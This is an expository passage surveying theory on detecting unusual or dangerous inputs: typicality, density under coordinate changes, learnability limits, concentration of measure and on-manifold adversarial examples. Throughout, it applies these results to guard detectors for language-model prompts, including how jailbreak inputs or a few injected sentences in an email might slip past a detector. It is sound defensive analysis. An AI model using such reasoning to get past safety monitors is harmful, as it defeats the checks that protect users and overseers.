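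Some detectors for language models rely on the same idea, including the one in *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026). The paper represents each text by 1,024 numbers and reports that the distances of safe texts from their mean closely follow the theoretical curve for a normal distribution.

Data can form a thin shell whether or not the manifold hypothesis is true. Normally distributed points in 1,024 dimensions form one, even though they can vary independently in every direction and the sphere midway through the shell's thickness has 1,023 dimensions. Their distances from the mean vary by 2% of the average, compared with about 16% for a normal distribution on a flat 20-dimensional surface. But a curved surface with few dimensions could also stay at a constant distance from the mean, as a circle does. The distances alone can't show which of these shapes the data have.

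Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice of boundary. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, and we toss it 100 times. The typical sequences have about 75 heads. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is not in the typical set, although it is about 850 billion times more likely than any particular sequence with 75. If we replace one typical sequence with the sequence of 100 heads, the new set is the same size as the old one and slightly more probable. If we use the typical set because it is small and contains nearly all the probability, the new set is better, and it counts 100 heads as normal.

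Typicality tests can still be useful. A run of 100 heads would make most people suspect a different coin, but that suspicion depends on which other coins they believe are around. Similarly, a typicality test works when the abnormal data fit the test's implicit assumptions about them.

### Density depends on the coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that density would be a bad guide to what is anomalous even if we knew it exactly. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 meter. Measured by side length, squares with sides of 0.1 and 0.9 meters have the same density. Measured by area, the small square has a density of 5 and the large one about 0.56, so the small one now counts as nine times as "normal" even though the squares are the same.

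The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates z = f(x) is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. Density goes down where f spreads points apart and up where f squeezes them together. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, one can choose f so that the density of every point matches almost any positive score one likes. In two or more dimensions, one can also swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Converting the data to a neat standard normal distribution therefore doesn't solve the problem.

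Another example uses generated colored pixels. Nearly all are close to black, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume that the near-black ones do, so their density is the same, and a density test doesn't flag them as unusual.

Mahalanobis distance stays the same when the coordinates are rescaled or rotated, but not when they are bent, and each layer of a neural network bends them. An item's rank by distance can therefore change from one layer to the next. Text has probabilities instead of densities, but Le Lan and Dinh note that those probabilities also depend on arbitrary choices, such as how a model divides text into tokens.

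One remedy is to score each item by the ratio between its density under the normal data and its density under a background distribution that represents the anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. However, choosing the background distribution requires guessing what the anomalies look like. A guard model in effect learns such a ratio from its labelled examples.

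### Is the model to blame?

Zhang and colleagues think the generative models are at fault. CIFAR-10 wouldn't contain house numbers however large it grew, so their true density under its distribution should be zero, and changing coordinates can't make it positive. A perfect model would therefore separate the two datasets perfectly, and a real model fails because it gives house numbers too high a density.

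A tiny error in a model's probabilities can make every foreign picture look likelier than every normal one. In a simple example, a million normal pictures are equally likely and 10,000 foreign ones never occur. A model that wrongly shifts 1% of the probability evenly to the foreign pictures gives each of them a probability of 1 in a million, and each normal picture 0.99 in a million. This error would be hard to detect with the usual checks on a generator, because 99% of the pictures that the model generates are still normal and its average log-probability on normal data falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 foreign pictures, an error of 0.01% has the same effect.

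*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) made a similar diagnosis and gave an example of a badly chosen model that assigns its highest likelihood to a point that is very unusual in the real data. By contrast, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalized typicality test worked well in the settings where likelihood had failed, and concluded that those failures don't prove the models were wrong. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a test may succeed by compensating for the models' errors.

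The disagreement is ultimately about whether normal and abnormal data overlap. Zhang and colleagues admit that they can't test their assumption that the two don't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding even a tiny amount of normally distributed noise to the pictures would give every possible picture a positive density. If the two do overlap, a better model of normal data may make a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating one trained copy of Glow as the true distribution and training a second copy on 40,000 of its pictures. The second, imperfect copy distinguished those pictures from photos of faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first copy.

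Zhang and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for images of house numbers and animals, but much less so for prompts, because ordinary users also ask about locks, poisons and passwords. Better density estimates would help detect gibberish given to a language model, but would still miss many dangerous prompts that resemble ordinary ones.

### Choosing features without seeing the danger

Most current detectors measure distance between activations rather than densities of raw inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this can also fail. They trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Features that distinguish cats from dogs aren't needed to tell cats from trucks, so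 training didn't push the network to learn them.

Larger networks trained on ImageNet did better, but not well enough to remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from both normal and foreign images to roughly estimate the best a detector could do. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder collections. Mahalanobis distance did worse, partly because it counts many directions that are irrelevant to the difference between normal and foreign images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign collection hurt with others. Finding them also required examples of the foreign images, and a developer who has examples of the danger could train a guard model instead.

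### What a sample of normal data can teach

The failures described so far are specific to particular scores. Learning theorists study whether any method could succeed, given enough normal data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if some method's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate guaranteed for every permitted pair of normal and dangerous distributions. The method must learn from normal data alone, without information about the share α of future items that will be dangerous.

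They prove that detection is learnable only if, for every α from 0 up to 1,

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

In the simplest case, R_in is the false positive rate, R_out is the share of dangerous items missed, and R_α is their average, weighted by α. (Strictly, each minimum is a greatest lower bound.) The right-hand side is normally zero, because a detector can avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. The equation then holds only if a single detector can make almost no errors of either kind. When α is one half, R_α is at least (1 − TV)/2 by the total variation bound, so the equation fails if the two distributions overlap at all. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable when every pair of distributions is allowed.

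Even if normal and dangerous items don't overlap, normal data may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose normal items can fall anywhere on a line except at one point, and all the dangerous items sit at that point. No number of normal items will reveal where it is. Fang and colleagues proved that learning fails even without overlap for a broad class of detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this to detectors of any complexity, even if the sample size needed can vary between distributions. For any method, some non-overlapping distributions give an expected error of at least about α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of items that are dangerous. If one item in 10,000 is dangerous, that is 99.99% of the error from never flagging anything.

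Both papers also give extra assumptions that make detection learnable. In the table, "fixed sample" means that, for a given accuracy, one sample size is enough for every permitted distribution.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Is detection learnable? | Could a deployed language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A known minimum gap between normal and dangerous items | Yes, with a fixed sample if the normal region has a known maximum size | Perhaps for gibberish, rarely for fluent requests |
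| A density that changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes, with a fixed sample if the normal region has a known maximum size | Only as an approximation |
| A convex normal region and a continuous distribution | Yes, but without a fixed sample | Unlikely |
| A finite number of possible inputs, for neural-network detectors | Yes | Yes, but the number is astronomical |

The first assumption, a natural one for a distance detector, is that every dangerous item is more than τ away from every normal one. The developer can then draw a ball of radius τ around each reference item and flag whatever falls outside all the balls. This is the nearest-neighbor rule with k = 1. It never misses a dangerous item, and its false positives decline as the reference sample grows. Fang and colleagues confirm that when there is such a gap, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector also approaches the best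 achievable error under suitable conditions.

The developer can easily ensure a known maximum size by rescaling every list of activations to the same length. A gap is harder to guarantee. Strings of random characters may well lie far from ordinary prompts, but when a burglar and a locksmith send the same words, the gap is zero. The developer must also know τ beforehand, and can't work it out from a sample of normal data. Even if there is a gap, the number of balls needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the normal region.

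Gradual change in the density works because it keeps most items of one kind away from the other kind. Prompts form a finite set, so their activations have no density in the strict sense. A smooth approximation might be enough, but the two kinds would still have to not overlap. Convexity requires every point on a straight line between two normal points to be normal too, which fails if normal activations form separate clusters or a curved surface.

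Prompts do satisfy the last assumption. GPT-2's vocabulary and maximum length allow about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of full length. But if the developer assumes only that no prompt is both normal and dangerous, the only prompts known to be safe are those in the reference data, so the detector would have to flag every prompt that doesn't match one of them word for word.

Fang and colleagues also prove a positive result for cases where there are finitely many possible normal distributions and, for each one, a single detector works well against every danger that may accompany it. They consider the finite number realistic because researchers have only finitely many data sets. That seems too generous, since a data set is a sample from a distribution, and what users ask can shift in endless small ways.

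All these theorems concern the worst permitted case, and they don't account for limits on computation, which can make detection even harder. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because nobody picks the test data to defeat them. This is a fair description of accidents, but an adaptive attacker does pick inputs to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest letting the detector examine a batch of items together. A detector can infer little about a sender from a single question about locks, but it may be able to infer a good deal more from fifty questions sent by the same account.

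## Does high-dimensional geometry make undetected attacks inevitable?

In 2013, researchers showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Most early defenses soon failed, and in 2018 several groups offered a mathematical explanation. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. If the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong isn't tiny, almost every input is close to one that the classifier gets wrong.

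The same theorems apply to a detector, because it is a classifier with two labels, "flag" and "pass". They guarantee that attackers can always get past it only under assumptions that real images mostly don't meet and that prompts probably don't meet either.

### Why everything is close to a large set

The ε-expansion of a set A, written A(ε), contains every point within distance ε of A. If A is the southern half of an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, and ε is 0.1, the expansion adds a strip that reaches about 6 degrees north of the equator, and it covers 55% of the globe. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,000 dimensions, expanding one half by the same distance covers about 99.9% of the sphere.

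This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. On a globe, the points at latitude θ form a circle whose length is proportional to cos θ. In n dimensions, they form a smaller sphere whose size is proportional to (cos θ)ⁿ⁻². At θ = 0.1 radians, cos θ is about 0.995, so the globe's circle is barely shorter than the equator. But 0.995⁹⁹⁸ is about 0.007, so in 1,000 dimensions the slice at that latitude is less than 1% the size of the equator.

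The choice of poles is arbitrary, so nearly all the points also lie near any other equator. Mathematicians call this kind of behavior concentration of measure, where "measure" means area, volume or probability.

### The theorem for a sphere

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface, and a classifier labels every point. Let c be a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. Let V be the highest density of class c's inputs, divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the whole sphere. V is 1 if those inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, and 1,000 if they are spread evenly over a thousandth of it.

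Now draw a random input x from class c. With probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

either the classifier mislabels x, or some point within ε of x has a different label. The proof has five steps.

1. Let R be the region with label c, and let B be the rest of the sphere. R covers at most half of the sphere, so B covers at least half.
2. Among all sets that cover at least half of a sphere, none has a smaller ε-expansion than a hemisphere. This is a version of the isoperimetric inequality, which the mathematician Paul Lévy proved.
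3. The ε-expansion of a hemisphere covers at least 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. The exponential comes from the shrinking slices, because cos θ is never more than exp(−θ²/2) between the equator and the pole. B(ε) therefore covers at least this much too.
4. Call an input from class c "safe" if its label is correct and every point within ε has the same label. Safe inputs all lie outside B(ε), in a region that covers at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
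5. The probability that an input from class c falls in any region is at most V times the share of the sphere that the region covers. A random input is therefore safe with probability at most V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2). Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

The shape of R never enters the proof, so a cleverly drawn boundary is no way out.

For n = 1,000, V = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is 0.0068 and the bound is about 99.6%. A step of 0.1 is small, since two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.57 apart. If V is 1,000,000 instead, the bound at ε = 0.1 is far below zero and therefore uninformative. Raising the bound to 99% then requires an ε of about 0.19, which is still only 12% of the typical distance.

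### How large V can be

In 1,000 dimensions, a class that covers only a millionth of the sphere can still be widely spread. A round cap with that area stretches from the pole to within about 9 degrees of the equator. For a cap that stretches only 30 degrees from the pole, V is more than 10³⁰², and the bound stays below zero until ε reaches about 68 degrees, which is more than the cap's full width of 60 degrees.

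If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as the manifold hypothesis holds, they cover none of the sphere's area, so V is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing for any ε. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to the data thickens the surface. This makes V finite, but V can still be extremely large if the layer is thin.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, which fill a cube instead of a sphere. If U is the class's highest density and its label again covers at most half of the space, the guaranteed probability is 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε). For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. In an image with 3,072 values, a step of length 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about 4.6 of the 255 brightness levels, which many people would overlook. But U is 1 only when every pixel varies independently over its full range,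 as in visual static. Neighboring pixels in real images tend to be similar, which makes U much larger.

More pixels don't automatically make attacks easier. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST's handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the attacker's unavoidable advantage stays the same, because the picture and the change needed to attack it both become b times as large. They also found that CIFAR-10 photos, with 3,072 values each, were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136. They think this is at least partly because photos are more varied and so less tightly concentrated.

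### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect in a deliberately simple setting. The data were points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a neural network had to decide which sphere each point came from. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

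But there were errors. Gilmer and colleagues started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along the sphere for the nearest error. The average distance to it was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that errors this close are unavoidable for any network that makes errors at all often. If a network mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most approximately

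Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of a standard normal. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of 1 in 10 million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance. The networks they trained had errors almost as far away as the formula allows, so their boundaries were about as good as their error rates permitted.

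If a network classifies every possible input correctly, an attacker has no errors to find. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network by using a simpler design that suited the problem and unlimited training data. When they limited it to a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its 500 key coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. Each coefficient was slightly wrong in its own direction. These inaccuracies canceled out on a typical input, but an attacker can choose an input where they add up.

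These errors would also be very hard to detect by distance. They lie exactly on the sphere, so their distance from its center is normal. Their distance to the nearest of 10,000 reference points would usually look normal too. That distance is about 1.3 for a typical normal point, and a step of 0.18 in a direction unrelated to the reference points would usually change it by less than 0.01. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that in this setting there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" of an adversarial example.

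### Any space that concentrates

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that spheres are only one case of a concentrated space. For any distance b, let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set whose own probability is at least one half. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly toward zero as b grows.

Let E be a set of errors with probability p under the natural distribution of inputs. If p is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Suppose instead that a set S, with probability at least one half, lies farther than b₁ from every error. Then the points within b₁ of S have probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − p. The remaining points have probability less than p, so they can't include all of E. Some error must therefore lie within b₁ of S, which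 contradicts the definition of S.

The inputs within b₁ of an error have a total probability above one half. Expanding that set by a further distance b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) of the probability. Almost every input is therefore within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E can be any undesirable event, such as a detector failing to flag a dangerous prompt. The proof does not require E to consist of errors.

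### Counting token edits

A natural measure of the distance between two prompts is the number of token replacements needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a prompt has n = 1,000 tokens, each drawn independently. Let S be any set of prompts with a total probability of 1%, and let f(x) be the smallest number of replacements that turns prompt x into a member of S.

Replacing one token changes f by at most 1. By a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that f is at least t below its mean, a, is therefore at most exp(−2t²/n). The same bound applies to the probability that f is at least t above a.

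Every prompt in S has f = 0, which is a below the mean. This happens with probability 1%, so

0.01 ≤ exp(−2a²/n), which gives a ≤ √(n·ln(100)/2) ≈ 48.

The mean distance to S is therefore at most 48 edits. At most 1% of prompts exceed the mean by more than 48 edits, so at least 99% of prompts are within about 96 edits of S, whatever S contains.

In general, if S has probability p, the number of edits that reaches all but a share δ of prompts is at most

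√(n·ln(1/p)/2) + √(n·ln(1/δ)/2)

The table gives the result for δ = 1%.

| Probability of S | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 96 | 960 |
| 1 in a million | 41 | 131 | 1,311 |
| 1 in a trillion | 52 | 166 | 1,655 |

The number of edits grows with the square root of the prompt's length, so the edits affect only a tiny share of a long prompt. The number also grows very slowly as S becomes rarer. If this held for real prompts, lowering a detector's miss rate would do little to keep its misses far from ordinary prompts.

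But it doesn't describe real prompts, because independently chosen tokens produce gibberish and the words in a real sentence depend heavily on each other. This dependence can put a detector's mistakes far from most prompts. Suppose 99% of prompts are in English and 1% are in Swahili, and the detector makes mistakes only in Swahili. Up to 1% of prompts could then be mistakes, but turning an English prompt into one of them would require replacing nearly every token.

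In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved a version for dependent sequences. An adversary watches a random process produce a sequence and can overwrite a limited number of items along the way. Every later item then depends on the altered history. With on the order of √(n·ln(1/(pδ))) changes, the adversary can make the sequence end up in S with probability 1 − δ. This allows for realistic grammar, but each overwritten word may change everything after it, so the final text may have little in common with what the process would otherwise have produced. The result therefore applies better to someone who interferes while a language model is writing than to someone who edits a finished prompt.

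### Finding the nearby errors

The theorems above prove that errors exist nearby but don't give a way to find them. Random sampling near an input is unlikely to find one, because the set of errors can be close to almost every input while filling a vanishingly small fraction of the space around each.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) asked in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* whether this difficulty could protect a classifier, much as the difficulty of certain calculations protects encrypted messages. They proved that it can't when the coordinates of the input are independent. If the classifier has a constant error rate, an attacker can find an error in polynomial time by changing about √n of the n coordinates. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the classifier, but must be able to draw natural inputs, submit queries and find out which answers are wrong.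 Etesami and colleagues extended this result to error rates as low as 1 divided by a polynomial in n.

They also found that an efficient attack must try inputs far from its starting point, even though the error it's looking for is close. An attack that fixes all its queries in advance would need exponentially many. A provider who examines many requests from one account together might therefore notice the search, even if the final input looks ordinary.

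*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) points out that the efficient attack doesn't cover other distributions or distance measures. This left open whether computational difficulty could protect a classifier on some other problem.

### From classifiers to detectors

The sphere theorem applies directly to a detector that flags only a small part of the space. Dangerous inputs are the chosen class, and most of those the detector flags would lie close to an input that it passes, provided V is small. A distance detector usually flags more than half of the space, so the theorem can't be applied to dangerous inputs. It applies to normal ones instead, and implies that most of them are a short step from being flagged. Shafahi and colleagues noted the same effect in classifiers that can answer "I don't know", where an attacker may be unable to force a wrong label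 but can easily push inputs into "I don't know". For a detector, this means false alarms, which could be a serious nuisance but don't let a dangerous request through.

The general theorem has no such restriction, so it applies to the set E of dangerous inputs that the detector misses. If E has positive probability in ordinary traffic, and that traffic is concentrated enough, then almost every normal input is close to one in E.

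The theorem gives no information if E has a natural probability of zero, and almost none if the probability is very small. If the probability that ordinary users would ever type the gibberish from an automated jailbreak is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the formula for independent tokens allows 1,121 edits to a 1,000-token prompt, which is no constraint because 1,000 edits can turn any prompt into any other. The theorems therefore can't show whether a detector that catches everything in ordinary traffic also catches artificial attacks, or how far away any missed attacks would be.

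The altered input must also still be dangerous. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish several definitions of an adversarial example in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. Shafahi and colleagues compare the label of the altered input with the true class of the original. By that definition, even a perfect detector has adversarial examples, because a request for explosives can be edited into a request for a cake recipe, which the detector correctly allows. Gilmer and colleagues, and Mahloujifar and colleagues, count only altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Their theorems avoid this problem but don't apply to a perfect classifier.

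An attacker who wants one particular kind of help must reach a smaller set of inputs than one who would accept anything dangerous. If the space is concentrated, this adds little to the distance the attacker must cover. In the table, making the set 10,000 times rarer raises the number of edits for a 1,000-token prompt from 96 to 131. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly found in image experiments that forcing a chosen wrong label took only slightly larger changes than forcing any wrong label.

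It's also doubtful that closeness matters much for prompts. Someone altering a photo to fool a classifier wants the change to be small so that the photo looks the same to a person. Someone writing a jailbreak can usually send any text, and needs only one dangerous prompt that the detector misses, however far it is from a normal one. If one ordinary prompt in a million is dangerous and goes undetected, the attacker may be able to find one without relying on geometry. Closeness matters more when the attacker controls only part of the input, such as a few sentences in a long email that an AI agent will read.

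High dimensions can also help the defender. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) describes a theorem that Gorban and Tyukin proved in 2017. If a finite sample of points is spread uniformly and the dimension is high enough, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate any one point from all the others. For example, on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can cut off the cap within 60 degrees of a known attack. The chance that any of a billion random points falls inside that cap is less than 10⁻⁵⁰.

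This is consistent with the earlier theorems because they concern error sets with positive probability, which must extend across an enormous part of the sphere. A billion points are a finite sample and have no area. But the boundary protects only against the known attack and close variations on it. Drawing the boundary also requires an example of the attack, which a distance detector is not supposed to need.

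### When a robust classifier exists

People recognize a photo of a dog even after small changes to its pixels, so at least one fairly robust classifier of photos exists. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the existence of such a classifier implies about photos.

Suppose the data lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of inputs even after an attacker moves each one by up to ε. Pal and colleagues proved that at least one class must then have 1 − δ of its probability inside a set with a volume of at most

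C·exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The inputs that resist attack are those more than ε inside the region's boundary, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball that shrinks from radius 1 to radius 0.9 keeps only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ of its volume. Robust classification is therefore possible only when data occupy a minute part of the space (apart from trivial cases, such as always answering "dog" when 95% of the pictures show dogs).

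Concentrating each class in a small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be well separated. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of another class's set. Under these conditions, there is a classifier that is wrong on at most δ + γ of inputs under attacks of size ε. It assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, with some adjustments where these regions overlap.

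In one of their examples, the data lie on a sphere. The first class surrounds a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The density of the first class is infinite at P, so V is infinite and the bound from Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. A flat cut along the edge of the first class separates the two classes. An attacker who can move each input by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut, and in high dimensions almost none of the second class. If the classes are equally common, the attacker can make the classifier fail on about 5% of inputs.

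For a detector, the two classes are normal and dangerous inputs, and the requirement is similar to the minimum gap that Fang and colleagues used to show that detection is learnable. The requirement therefore also fails when normal and dangerous prompts look alike. The theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but Pal and colleagues give no general method for finding one. Finding one would be even harder for a developer who has only normal data.

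### Measuring concentration in real images

Whether the 2018 theorems explain the weakness of real classifiers depends on how concentrated real data are, and researchers have measured this for images. (The word is confusing here. Pal and colleagues call data "concentrated" when they occupy a tiny volume. In the other theorems, data are concentrated when almost all of them lie close to every set that isn't tiny, which is nearly the opposite.)

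Gilmer and colleagues found an early sign that digits behave differently from spheres. They constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST images whose average distance from a random image was 6.59. An ordinary network got only 0.7% of images wrong, but the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. The network's errors could therefore have been about five times farther away.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a more systematic method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for the set that contains a given share of the images and has the smallest expansion. If even this set expands to cover most images, every classifier whose error rate equals that share is vulnerable. If it barely expands, concentration doesn't force classifiers to be vulnerable.

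The search can miss the best set, so its results overstate the effect of concentration. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* by considering sets with a single flat boundary. They tested the method on artificial data from a 784-dimensional normal distribution, where the exact answer is known. A set containing half of the data should have expanded to contain 84.13% of it, and they measured 84.18%.

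The table compares these sets with the errors of classifiers trained to resist attacks. The first figure in each pair is the share of images in the error set, and the second is the share from which an attacker can reach it. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each one by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Error set | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 1.20% → 10.70% | 12.70% → 52.96% |
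| *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, error rate near the classifier's | 1.35% → 8.28% | 14.22% → 29.21% |
| *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, main results | 1.15% → 7.24% | 5.94% → 18.13% |
| Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% → 1.75% | 5.22% → 6.28% |

The first measurements suggested that concentration could have explained most of the classifier's vulnerability on MNIST, but the tighter ones show that it can explain very little. A set with about 5% of CIFAR-10 images needs to grow by only about one percentage point, whereas the trained classifier's errors grew by 40 points from a higher starting rate. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of classifiers' vulnerability on these images.

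Zhang and Evans (2021) warn in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that these measurements don't mean a nearly invulnerable classifier is achievable. The measurements don't account for what the images show, so the set that expands least may be one that no sensible classifier would get wrong. With two round clusters of data, for example, that set lies at the far end of one cluster, where the correct label is obvious. Real classifiers make most of their mistakes on ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans therefore used labels from many people to estimate how ambiguous each CIFAR-10 image is, and considered only sets about as ambiguous as the images that real classifiers get wrong. This made their estimate of the best achievable robustness much lower. A similar problem may well arise with prompts, because many requests are ambiguous about whether the user means harm.

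All these measurements concern small pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photos to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the subject matter. Attacks became easier as resolution rose for every type of network they tested, including networks designed to resist attacks. This happened even though each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space at higher resolutions, which breaks the assumptions of the 2018 theorems and should, if anything, leave more room for robust classifiers. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the interaction between geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

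## Do adversarial inputs leave the surface of normal data?

By 2018, the most widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples was the off-manifold assumption. It holds that a classifier learns to label points on the surface where natural images lie, and that an adversarial change pushes an image off that surface, into a region where the classifier had no training data. If this is true, a developer could use a distance detector to catch attacks by measuring how far each image is from the surface, even without fixing the classifier.

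Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, describe some of the work that followed. One group used a generative model to show that adversarial images are improbable under the distribution of normal ones. Another found that the estimated intrinsic dimension around adversarial images differed from that around normal ones. Others built defenses that moved a suspicious image to the nearest point on a learned surface before classifying it. Kindermans and Staats note that attackers defeated two of the best-known such defenses. They think the idea was sound, but that learning an accurate surface was too hard.

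### Measuring the distance from the surface

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the assumption on a surface they had made themselves and so knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Each image has 784 pixel values, but for a given letter and font, six numbers determine all of them.

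To measure how far an altered image was from this surface, they searched for the six numbers that reproduced it most closely and measured the remaining difference. For almost all of the 4,377 adversarial images tested, the closest point on the surface was the original picture, so the adversarial change was nearly perpendicular to the surface.

The true surface is unknown for EMNIST, a larger dataset related to the MNIST digits, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it near each original image with a flat patch built from that image and 50 of its neighbors. The result for 3,837 adversarial images was much the same.

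Their explanation relies on the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error rises fastest. Most attacks follow this direction. After successful training, the error is close to zero everywhere on the nearby surface, so moving along the surface barely changes it. The gradient therefore has to point away from the surface.

Stutz and colleagues warn that their measurements can't be used as a detector, because they require both the original image and the altered one, and a real detector has only the altered one. Normal images also lie some distance from an approximate surface, so the small extra distance added by an alteration can easily be missed.

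### Errors on the surface

Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial images on the surface. For each class of image, they trained a generative model in which an encoder compresses an image into ten numbers and a decoder turns any ten numbers into an image. Every image the decoder produces lies on the learned surface, so the researchers changed the ten numbers instead of the pixels until the classifier made a mistake.

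They found such images, though with much more difficulty. The changes in these images were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary adversarial changes look like random noise.

An adversarial example on the surface of normal data (on-manifold) must still belong to its original class. Moving along the surface can turn a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that answers "6" is then correct. Stutz and colleagues tried to keep examples in their original class by giving each class its own generative model. Kindermans and Staats object that this treats the classes as completely separate, even though a handwritten 7 and 1 can be indistinguishable.

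Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on new images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The error rate and the on-manifold success rate fell together closely for letters and digits, and more loosely for clothing. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are the same mistakes any classifier makes on new images, but found by an attacker's deliberate search.

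### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggest why such a short step off the surface is enough. In their analogy, all natural images lie on a flat sheet floating halfway up a room, with cats and dogs scattered across it. They argue that a classifier's boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than separating them with vertical walls as one might expect. The network labels everything above the boundary "cat" and everything below it "dog".

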